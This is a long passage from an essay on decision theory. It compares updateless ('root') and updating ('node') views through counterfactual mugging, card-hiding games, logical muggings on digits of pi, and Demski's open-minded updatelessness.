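Some people would find it natural for Alice to care about the branch where her card is High if that branch existed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a card dealt by a quantum process is High in some worlds and Low in others, and the Alices with High cards are as real as this one. Hiding her Low card would then help them. Nesov rules out this answer in *Counterfactual Mugging* by making the coin deterministic.

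We can replace the two branches with two people. A coin toss picks one of two strangers, and Omega asks her for $100. If she pays, the other stranger receives $10,000. Before the toss, both would have signed a contract requiring whoever was picked to pay. Without a contract, the one who was picked has a reason to pay only if she cares at least slightly about the other. We might think her mean for refusing, but we wouldn't normally say she had reasoned badly. Someone who refuses Omega in Nesov's version has an even better excuse, because the person who would have received the $10,000 doesn't exist.

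The objection to this approach is that it changes what Alice wants. Garrabrant's Alice cares only about her money, so if she should hide a Low card, it can't be because of a concern she doesn't have.

A defender of the root view could answer that Alice cared about losses with either card before the deal, and that seeing her card gives her no reason to value anything differently. But she cared about the High branch then because she might end up in it. She still minds losing a dollar as much as she did, but the probability that she will lose one in that branch has changed, as it should on the node view once she sees her card.

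We can even write the node view as a version of the root view with peculiar preferences. Dai's formula adds up the value of every history using the prior. If we give the same fixed value to every history in which Alice doesn't see the card she is now looking at, those histories no longer affect the comparison, and showing a Low card has the highest value under the formula. But it is simpler to say that Alice values her money as she always did and has updated her probabilities. With the peculiar preferences, she would have to stop valuing High histories whenever she saw a Low card, and Low histories whenever she saw a High one.

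Concern for the player with the High card also isn't enough by itself to make Alice hide a Low one. If she follows causal decision theory, she will see no way to help that player, because Bob formed his view of her before she chose, and showing the Low card now doesn't change what he would have said about a hidden High one. An evidential decision theorist with the same concern would hide the Low card, because showing it is evidence that she is someone who shows Low cards, and such a person would have lost a dollar with a High card. A causal decision theorist who thinks she may be simulated does see a way to help, because a simulation can influence Bob directly.

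### Risks already run

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that a risk can matter after it has passed, even to someone who doesn't care about other possible selves. He was defending people whose preferences break the rules of expected utility theory. Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Arranged as a decision tree, it starts with an 89 per cent chance that you receive a fixed prize and make no choice. Otherwise, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11.

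If the fixed prize is also $1 million, many people would plan to take the certain million, because they would then be sure of getting rich. If it is nothing, they would plan to gamble, because they would probably end up with nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger sum. But by the time they reach the choice, they have missed the fixed prize, whatever it was, so separability requires them to choose the same way in both cases.

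Critics had argued that people with such preferences will plan one thing because of the fixed prize and do another once it is out of reach. Machina replied that this follows only if they ignore the fixed prize once they have missed it, which people with these preferences have no reason to do. They can evaluate each remaining option as part of the whole gamble they started with, including the parts that didn't come up, and they will then do what they planned. In his view, a risk that someone has run is over but still affects what they want next, just as a meal they have eaten affects how much they want dinner.

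His example of the mother with one treat makes the same point. After the coin has favoured Abigail, her brother could point out that their mother would rather toss a coin than give Abigail the treat, and ask for another toss. She would tell him that he has already had his chance. Giving Abigail the treat is now fair because of that toss, even though it is over.

As with the mother, a defender of separability can describe the outcomes more fully. Receiving nothing after passing up a guaranteed fortune may be worse than receiving nothing after a long shot, because it brings regret. If so, these are different outcomes, and both lie on the branch that the person has reached. But if every difference in history could count as a difference in outcome, separability would no longer rule anything out, so its defenders have to say which differences a rational person may care about.

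Machina's argument gives Alice little help, whichever side is right about this. He was defending people for whom the value of one branch depends on what the others hold. Alice's expected loss is half her loss with a High card plus half her loss with a Low one, so a fixed High-card loss adds the same amount to both of her options. If that loss is fixed at 25 cents, her expected loss is 12.5 cents if she shows a Low card and 25 cents if she hides it. She prefers to hide only if deciding to show raises the loss on the High branch, in this case to a dollar. Machina's argument lets her count the High branch, but it doesn't show that her present choice can change the loss there.

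Suppose Alice dislikes having run a risk. If she would have lost a dollar with a High card, having narrowly escaped that loss feels as bad to her as losing 30 cents. An evidential decision theorist would hide the card, since showing it would reveal that she had run the risk all along, and 30 cents is more than 25. A causal decision theorist would show the card and save the 25 cents, since whether she ran the risk was already settled when the card was dealt. In both cases Alice is minimising something other than money, so neither answers the question about Garrabrant's Alice.

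### When both sides of the coin pay

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a 2019 symmetric version of Nesov's problem, is meant to avoid relying on any special concern. Omega, now a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells you the result. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average from the root |
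|---|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who chooses from the root pays and ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. An agent who chooses from the node, and takes as given what she would have done after the other result, saves $100 by refusing, so she refuses after either result and gets nothing.

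She is $9,900 worse off on the branch that actually happened, so she can't dismiss the loss as hypothetical. This refutes a simple version of the irrelevance objection, on which an agent can safely ignore what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. Even an agent that cares only about the money it actually receives can have a reason to care about what it would have done in those circumstances.

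The name fits because what you want after heads conflicts with what you want after tails. After heads, you would most like to have a policy of refusing now and paying after tails, which would get you $10,000. After tails, you would most like the reverse. If you act on your preference in each case, you refuse whichever way the coin lands and get nothing.

Someone who chooses from the node may still pay. After heads, an evidential decision theorist can reason that she would have faced the same considerations after tails, so paying now is strong evidence that she would have paid then. She expects $9,900 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so she pays, even though she gives no weight to what she would gain or lose after tails. This makes the problem much like the original Newcomb's problem. Raising the price after tails to $200 would weaken the evidence, because someone might pay $100 after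 heads but refuse to pay $200 after tails. A policy of paying in both cases would still beat refusing in both by at least $9,800.

Some people take the result as a reason to pay in Nesov's original problem too, arguing that it would be arbitrary to count unrealised branches only when doing so makes you richer. But in the symmetric version, what you would have done on the other branch helps to determine what you receive on this one. In Nesov's version and in the card game, you would have to count the gains and losses on the other branch in their own right. An agent that cares only about what actually happens to it can therefore consistently take the other branch into account in the symmetric version and ignore it in the other two.

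By that rule, Alice has no reason to hide. A result like the one in the table would require hiding to leave her better off with either card, but with a Low card it leaves her worse off.

### When the choice falls mostly on one side

In counterfactual mugging, only someone on the losing side of the coin gets to choose. A puzzle known as Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, after its inventor's pseudonym, has a milder form of the same imbalance. ("Anthropic" problems are about what to infer from the fact that you exist or are in a particular position, and they often involve copying people or erasing their memories. This one does neither.)

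Ten people want to raise money for the same charity. They go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them is chosen at random to be a "decider". If it lands tails, nine are. Each decider learns that she is one, but not how many others there are. She then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "nay", the charity gets $700. If they all say "yea", it gets $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

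Before the toss, a policy of saying "yea" is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550, so the group should agree to say "nay" for a certain $700. But someone who learns that she is a decider was nine times as likely to be chosen after tails as after heads, so she should now give tails a probability of 90 per cent. If she assumes that all the deciders will answer as she does, "yea" is worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, which is more than $700. Any decider could reason in the same way, although the group as a whole has learned nothing, since it was certain to contain a decider.

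Her probability of 90 per cent is correct, but she wrongly combines it with the assumption that her answer settles the whole result. After tails, nine people each claim full credit for the same $1,000 donation. If each decider takes credit only for her share, "yea" is worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140, so "nay" is better by the same ratio as before the toss.

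She could also treat the other deciders' answers as fixed, like the driver who changes only his present turn. If she expects them to say "nay", she should too, because "yea" would be worth only $10. But if she expects them to say "yea", she should say "yea", which is worth $910, while "nay" is worth only $70. So both the best policy, "nay", and the worse policy, "yea", pass the test, as in the card game with a single simulation.

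We can get from here to counterfactual mugging in a few steps. Suppose ten copies of you share a bank account. A fair coin decides whether accepting an offer will cost the account $1 or bring it $5. If accepting would cost $1, nine copies get to choose, and if it would bring $5, only one does. The copies all choose alike, and their choice is carried out once. From the root, accepting is worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2. If a copy who gets to choose treats her choice as deciding the whole outcome, she calculates 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40 and refuses. If she takes credit only for her share, she calculates 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1/9 = $0.40 and accepts.

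The number of copies can be increased to N, with N − 1 choosing on the losing side and one on the winning side. A chooser who takes only her share of the credit then values accepting at $5/N − $1/N, or $4/N, which is positive however large N is. With a million copies, she should accept even though she is almost certain that accepting will cost the account a dollar. In the limit, this becomes counterfactual mugging with smaller sums, since nobody on the winning side chooses and the $5 depends only on what a chooser would have done on the losing side.

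The comparison gives the root view an argument from continuity. If you should accept when one copy in a million chooses on the winning side, it seems odd to refuse when none does. But on the node view, the step from one to none matters. As long as one copy chooses on the winning side, you might be that copy, and accepting might bring in $5. Without such a copy, you know that accepting will cost a dollar. Dividing up the credit no longer helps, because nobody on the winning side can receive a share.

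The argument also assumes that choosers should divide the credit. A chooser who thinks her choice settles everything will refuse once more than five in six of the choosers are on the losing side, and her decision doesn't change at the limit. Her policy does badly when judged from the root, but counting that against her assumes that policies should be judged from the root, which is the point in dispute.

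If Alice sees a Low card and trusts her eyes, she gives no probability to holding the High one. Nobody with a High card sees a Low one, so she can't be the player who would avoid losing a dollar by hiding her card, unless Bob's reasoning about her contains someone who sees what she sees.

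## Which starting point counts as the root

On the root view, Alice gives the High card some weight from her prior even after she has ruled it out. Garrabrant's rules set that weight at one half, and both players know the rules. Outside such games, an agent has held many different beliefs over its life, and the root view's recommendation can depend on which of them count as the prior.

### How the advice changes with the prior

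Let a be Alice's prior probability that the card is High, and let b be Bob's. Suppose for now that she would hide a High card in any case, so that she has only to decide what to do with a Low one. If she hides Low cards too, Bob says b about a hidden card, and she loses b² whichever card she holds. If she shows Low cards, she loses nothing with a Low card and a dollar with a High one, so she expects to lose a. Hiding is therefore the better policy only if

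a > b².

This always holds if they share a prior strictly between 0 and 1, but it can fail if their priors differ. When Bob's prior is 1/2, the threshold for Alice's is 1/4:

| Alice's prior for High | Expected loss if she hides Low cards | Expected loss if she shows them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $0.25 | $0.50 | Hide |
| 1/4 | $0.25 | $0.25 | Either |
| 1/5 | $0.25 | $0.20 | Show |
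| 0 | $0.25 | $0 | Show |

The last row gives the node view's answer. Once Alice has updated on her Low card, her probability for High is zero, and if she uses that as her prior, showing the card minimises her expected loss from the root. We can therefore describe the node view as the root view with the observation already in the prior. On this description, the two sides disagree about how much an agent should forget before choosing a policy.

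Alice has better options if she can also commit to showing High cards. If her prior for High is 1/5, her best policy is to hide every Low card and show High cards four times in five. Bob then gives a hidden card a 1/6 chance of being High, and she expects to lose about 18 cents. She thinks High cards are rare, so she expects to lose little by showing them, and doing so makes Bob think a hidden card is probably Low. If she can randomise in this way, her best policy is to hide Low cards at any prior above zero, and her prior affects only how often she shows High ones.

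Counterfactual mugging has no such complication, because you have nothing to choose after heads. If your prior probability for heads is h, paying after tails is worth

$10,000 × h − $100 × (1 − h),

which is positive only if h is above 1/101. With a prior of one half, you should pay. With a prior of 1/200, paying loses you $49.50 on average, and someone who chooses from the root will refuse.

### Whose beliefs, and from when?

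Wei Dai's AI never updates, so the natural prior for it is the one it started with. Meacham's cohesive decision theory likewise uses the agent's initial probabilities. This answer is definite but unattractive for people. Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to choosing from some earlier standpoint, says he doesn't know how to select one. As a child you may have followed a religion you now reject, and you knew less about nearly everything. If you go back to before you were born, it is unclear whether the imagined agent knows even basic logic.

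Carlsmith adds that the right standpoint may be one nobody has ever occupied. To decide to pay Omega, you have to consider the terms of the deal but ignore how the coin landed. In Nesov's story, though, you hear of the deal only after the toss, so you never knew the terms without knowing the result. You would have to construct the prior by removing one fact from your current beliefs, and you would need a rule for choosing which fact to remove.

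He also doubts that anyone could work out which policy is best from a very early standpoint. A hitchhiker who thinks back far enough might conclude that he should pay the driver, or that he should refuse to get into such cars at all, to discourage his younger self from going into the desert.

Another option is to use the beliefs you had when you adopted the root view, as in the "great commitment", but then your choice depends on when you happened to adopt it. Suppose that, before you hear of Omega's offer, you glimpse a coin as it lands and become 99.5 per cent sure that it shows tails. If you adopted the root view the day before, you will pay. If you adopt it just after the glimpse, your prior for heads is 1/200, and you will refuse. You have the same evidence in both cases by the time Omega asks.

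A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggested starting from the predictor instead. Suppose Omega tells you that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would give it $1 when that statement is false. The second prime is 3, so by your own beliefs you should keep the dollar. The commenter proposed asking how Omega chose the statement. If it picks true and false statements equally often, a policy of paying earns $49.50 on average, because you receive $100 when the statement is true and lose $1 when it is false. If it searches for complicated falsehoods, you should never pay, even when you can't tell that the statement is false.

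One participant in the same discussion objected to using Omega's beliefs. They argued that you shouldn't give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world you always thought extremely unlikely, just because Omega thought it likely. By your own prior, the deal is worth taking only if that world has a probability above about one in 100,000. They added that updateless decision theory is meant to leave the agent with no reason to change how it decides. An agent has no such reason if its policy is best by its own prior, but it may have one if the policy is based on someone else's.

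The first commenter conceded that you probably shouldn't pay over the second prime. But the two also discussed an Omega that names a plain contradiction, "P and not P". You should refuse if you choose a policy for that offer alone, but you might still pay if you choose one policy for every offer Omega might make and know that it selects statements fairly. So after an agent has settled on its own prior, it still has to decide how much of the problem to take as given.

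### When the coin is a digit of π

In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose it picks the trillionth digit before either of you knows what it is. An odd digit counts as tails and an even one as heads, and the terms are otherwise the same. The digit turns out to be odd, and Omega asks for $100.

A root for this problem has to specify how much the agent had thought, as well as what it had seen. Before anyone has done the calculation, the agent should think odd and even equally likely, and by that prior paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. But the agent can remove the uncertainty by thinking for long enough, without observing anything. If it works out the digit before choosing its policy, even has a probability of zero, and the agent will refuse to pay.

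Carlsmith uses the trillionth digit of π because it makes paying harder to defend by appeal to other possible selves. The digit is the same in every possible world, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads.

This matters to anyone who supports the root view with a claim about what exists. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a July 2026 post by the author who proposed the great commitment, argues that the root view needs such a claim when an agent has had no chance to commit itself. The agent might believe that other branches are real and that its choice affects them. It might instead believe that refusing to pay a blackmailer makes its present situation impossible, or that it is an abstract computation, which determines what happens in the physical world.

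Even if both of Alice's branches are real, it doesn't follow that she should weight them equally. Claiming that both are real helps even less in the π case. Dai commented on the post that being updateless about coins fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, but it seems to make no sense to think impossible ones do. He pointed out that the first versions of his theory do update on mathematics, and he didn't find his later attempt to change this very satisfying.

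The post's author suggested treating mathematical knowledge as another experience that could mislead you. You think you have worked out that the digit is odd, but you might be a deluded version of yourself and the digit might be even. Paying would then benefit someone real. A commenter replied with a difficulty raised by Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness about mathematics. Omega can predict how you would respond to a different coin toss by feeding your decision procedure a different observation. To predict how you would respond to a different digit, it must also interfere with any calculation of the digit you do in your head, and there is no principled way to identify the part of your thinking that does this calculation. The post's author thought that some part of the computation must be the relevant one, even if nobody knows how to find it, but later withdrew some of the argument's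 wording.

An agent can stop short of the logical version by forgetting its observations but never its calculations. Alice would then hide her Low card, and someone who knew the digit of π would keep the $100. A reader who proposed this to Soto accepted that such an agent would lose out in logical muggings, but expected them to be rare. Soto doubted that anyone can separate the two kinds of information sharply. If you read the digit off a calculator, for example, you have made an observation, but you know exactly what you would have known by working it out.

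### How long to think before choosing a policy

Anyone who wants to be updateless about mathematics has to decide when to stop thinking and choose. *Two Types of Updatelessness* raises this problem with a large random number that may or may not be prime. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 because a certain 100-digit number is not prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been. As before, you should pay if your prior for the winning side is above 1/101. Here is how an agent's answer could change as it thinks:

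| What the agent has worked out so far | Probability that the number is prime | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Pay |
| About one 100-digit number in 230 is prime | 1/230 | Refuse |
| This one is odd | about 1/115 | Refuse |
| It is not divisible by 3 | about 1/77 | Pay |
| It is divisible by 7 | 0 | Refuse |

The agent knows more at each step, but its answer changes three times. If it stops before the first step, it treats a very poor bet as an even one. If it thinks even less, it might not understand the offer, and its policy would be close to random. If it continues to the end, it refuses, as it would on the node view. The post's discussion did not produce a clear line between too updateless and not updateless enough.

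One commenter tried to avoid the problem by having the agent look only for short proofs about what its options lead to, while Omega can find longer ones. Omega can find proofs long enough to predict the agent, but settling the mathematical question takes an even longer proof. The agent finds a short proof that paying gains $10,000 if the answer goes one way and costs $100 if it goes the other. It finds no better result for refusing, so it pays.

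But the agent doesn't know that the question is hard. For all it can prove, Omega might settle the question easily, in which case Omega's test would be trivial and Omega would reward even people who refuse. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Another commenter replied that an agent could judge from experience that such questions are hard. It could use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements that improves with more computing time. The agent might run this method briefly, choose a policy based on the resulting probabilities, and then follow it. But these early probabilities may be very poor, which could make the policy very poor too.

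### A policy that never learns

A permanently fixed policy can also go wrong when the coin is ordinary. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, saying that it is still using the original toss. If that coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week to someone who pays after tails. The prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so each week's payment looks as good from the root as the first. An agent following this policy will have paid $10,000 after a hundred weeks, and will keep paying for as long as Omega asks.

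Some readers were happy to pay every week, and one asked how this differed from a single mugging for a larger sum. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition, and he came to prefer another. Suppose your prior gives some probability that you will be born on a planet of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards will reward you if your policy for Earth is to minimise expected loss from the node you have reached. You are born on Earth, and Omega offers you a counterfactual mugging.

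If the prior gives the lizard planet one chance in a million and the reward is worth $10 billion, the lizards add $10,000 to the average value of refusing. Paying Omega is worth less than $5,000 on average, so the best policy is to refuse. You will keep refusing however sure you become that you live on Earth and that the lizards don't exist. An agent that updates would ignore the lizards as soon as it saw that it was on Earth.

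One commenter replied that for every planet that rewards a policy there may be another that punishes it, so the two could cancel out. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem but didn't expect everything to cancel. Another commenter observed that ordinary agents can have bad priors too, and might give up apples for life in the hope of a reward after death. Demski answered that agents that update have ways to limit this problem, but that these don't help an updateless agent with the lizards.

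An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, as Dai's urn example showed. The difficulty is that its prior decides which observations it will respond to. In the comments, Demski gives the example of an AI that doesn't know whether it should value puppies or rainbows. It thinks the two equally likely and will find out which is right. A world full of rainbows scores 100 if rainbows are valuable, and a world full of puppies scores 90 if puppies are. The AI's best policy depends on whether each set of values is concerned only with the world in which it is the right one, or also with the world in which it isn't:

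| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever turns out not to be | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, the AI waits to find out what is valuable and then makes it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after it learns that it should value puppies.

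A defender of the root view can answer that an agent with such a prior does best by ignoring the discovery. But this helps only if the agent had good reason to trust the prior. When Alice uses a probability of one half, she relies on rules that are correct by stipulation, whereas a child's first beliefs, or the ones a programmer gives a machine, may be wrong.

### Possibilities that nobody foresaw

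In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the updateless approach is also limited by its assumption that the agent's earlier self could foresee every possibility. That assumption holds in a model whose prior covers everything that might happen. But a real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

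Suppose Alice has drawn a Low card when she learns of a house rule she had never imagined, that anyone who keeps a card hidden must pay a dollar. Her prior gave the rule no probability, so the policy she chose doesn't cover it. If she follows "always hide", she will lose $1.25. If she updates on everything, she will show the card, but then she is following the node view.

A third option is for her to add the new rule to her prior, but not what she saw on her card, and then compare her policies again. Always hiding now costs her $1.25 and always showing costs 50 cents, while showing only Low cards or only High ones costs a dollar. She should therefore show her card, even from the root. If the charge were only 10 cents, always hiding would cost 35 cents and would still be her best policy, so she would hide the Low card and pay the charge.

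This is the idea behind open-minded updatelessness, which a group of researchers proposed in 2023. The agent doesn't update its prior on ordinary evidence, such as the sight of a card, but it may revise the prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or when reflecting on philosophical principles changes its view of how to set a prior. It then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior.

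The proposal makes the choice of root less arbitrary. An agent can replace its childhood prior with one it now thinks reasonable, without having to give the Low card a probability of one. But the agent must distinguish new ideas from new evidence, and the house rule was both, since Alice had never imagined it before she learned that it was in force. And if an agent may revise its prior whenever it thinks of a better one, an Alice who holds a Low card might decide that the best prior already contains everything she knows. To prevent this, the proposal needs an independent account of what makes a prior good.

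Demski defends a version in which the agent treats the right prior as something it is still discovering. Suppose we know exactly what people value and are building an updateless AI to pursue it. We would want to give it a human prior, but we can't tell which of two candidates is correct, and the AI will be able to find out. If the AI commits to a compromise between them, the results could be disastrous by the standards of the correct one. We would want it to update on which prior is right, while staying updateless about coin flips. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

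He also describes a weaker condition, which lets an agent lag behind its evidence as long as it eventually catches up. The agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. With a lag of ten weeks, the agent will pay for ten weeks and then stop if Omega uses the same coin every week. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent will pay every time, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest toss. Demski uses this condition mainly to show what an agent loses if it never catches up, and doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality.

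His other suggestion is that the possible branches should bargain with each other instead of adding up their gains. Suppose that you have $500 and that Omega will ask five times about the same coin. If you add the results for heads and tails, you should pay all five times. If you multiply the final sums on the two branches, as one standard theory of bargaining does, you should pay only twice:

| Times you pay | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product |
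|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

This matches the feeling that it is sensible to pay at first but foolish to keep paying for ever. But Demski acknowledges that the suggestion is only a sketch, and that the agent in the tails branch has no motive to bargain, because the agent in the heads branch offers it nothing in return. The multiplication also makes the agent's choice depend on how much money it starts with, so the method departs from minimising expected loss even before the coin is tossed.

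### Is there a right amount to forget?

Defenders of the strict updateless view can object to all these compromises. An agent that expects to revise its prior may judge, by its present prior, that it should prevent the revision, so it has an incentive to make itself fully updateless. Demski replies that nobody has proved that fully updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. An agent with a broad prior could foresee being stuck with its early mistakes and might change itself to avoid them.

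Another reader objected that no kind of revision is safe in general, since Omega can exploit people who update on a coin flip and another predictor could exploit people who update on which prior they endorse. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen in the cases he wants to study. He also thought that an agent facing many muggings could pay in some and refuse in others, getting some of the benefit of each approach. The reader replied that the two approaches would still conflict just as much in each individual case.

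Soto argues that the conflict is unavoidable. If you work out the trillionth digit of π and let it influence your choices, you will do better wherever the digit is useful, such as in a quiz, but worse when Omega bases an offer on it. If you knew exactly which situations were coming, you could plan to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it with Omega, but agents rarely know this.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything first and then decided which information to use, that decision would itself depend on what it had learned. If the agent prevented this, it would be deciding from the prior again. He therefore thinks decision theory leaves open how much to update, and the best amount depends on what the agent believes about the situations it will face.

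The harm from choosing a bad starting point is clearest when two agents do it at once. Suppose two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses $1 and the other gains $1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if neither does, they crash and lose $10 each. Each driver starts with a prior that gives the other a 95 per cent chance of swerving. Under that prior, going straight is worth 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $10 = $0.45, while swerving is worth −$0.05. Each also sees that a driver who waits to learn what the other has decided can be pushed into swerving. Both therefore commit to going straight without waiting to learn the other's decision, which is the best policy under their prior, but the prior is badly wrong and they crash.

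Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self has to decide in advance which information to respond to, and may decide wrongly. A driver with the prior above could watch the other car lock its steering wheel and still go straight, because her policy tells her not to react. Another commenter instead attributed the problem to game theory, arguing that no theory of individual choice can guarantee good results when agents respond to one another's policies. Soto largely accepted this, but thought that agents might still find kinds of information that are safe to learn in practice, though only by relying on beliefs they already hold about one another.
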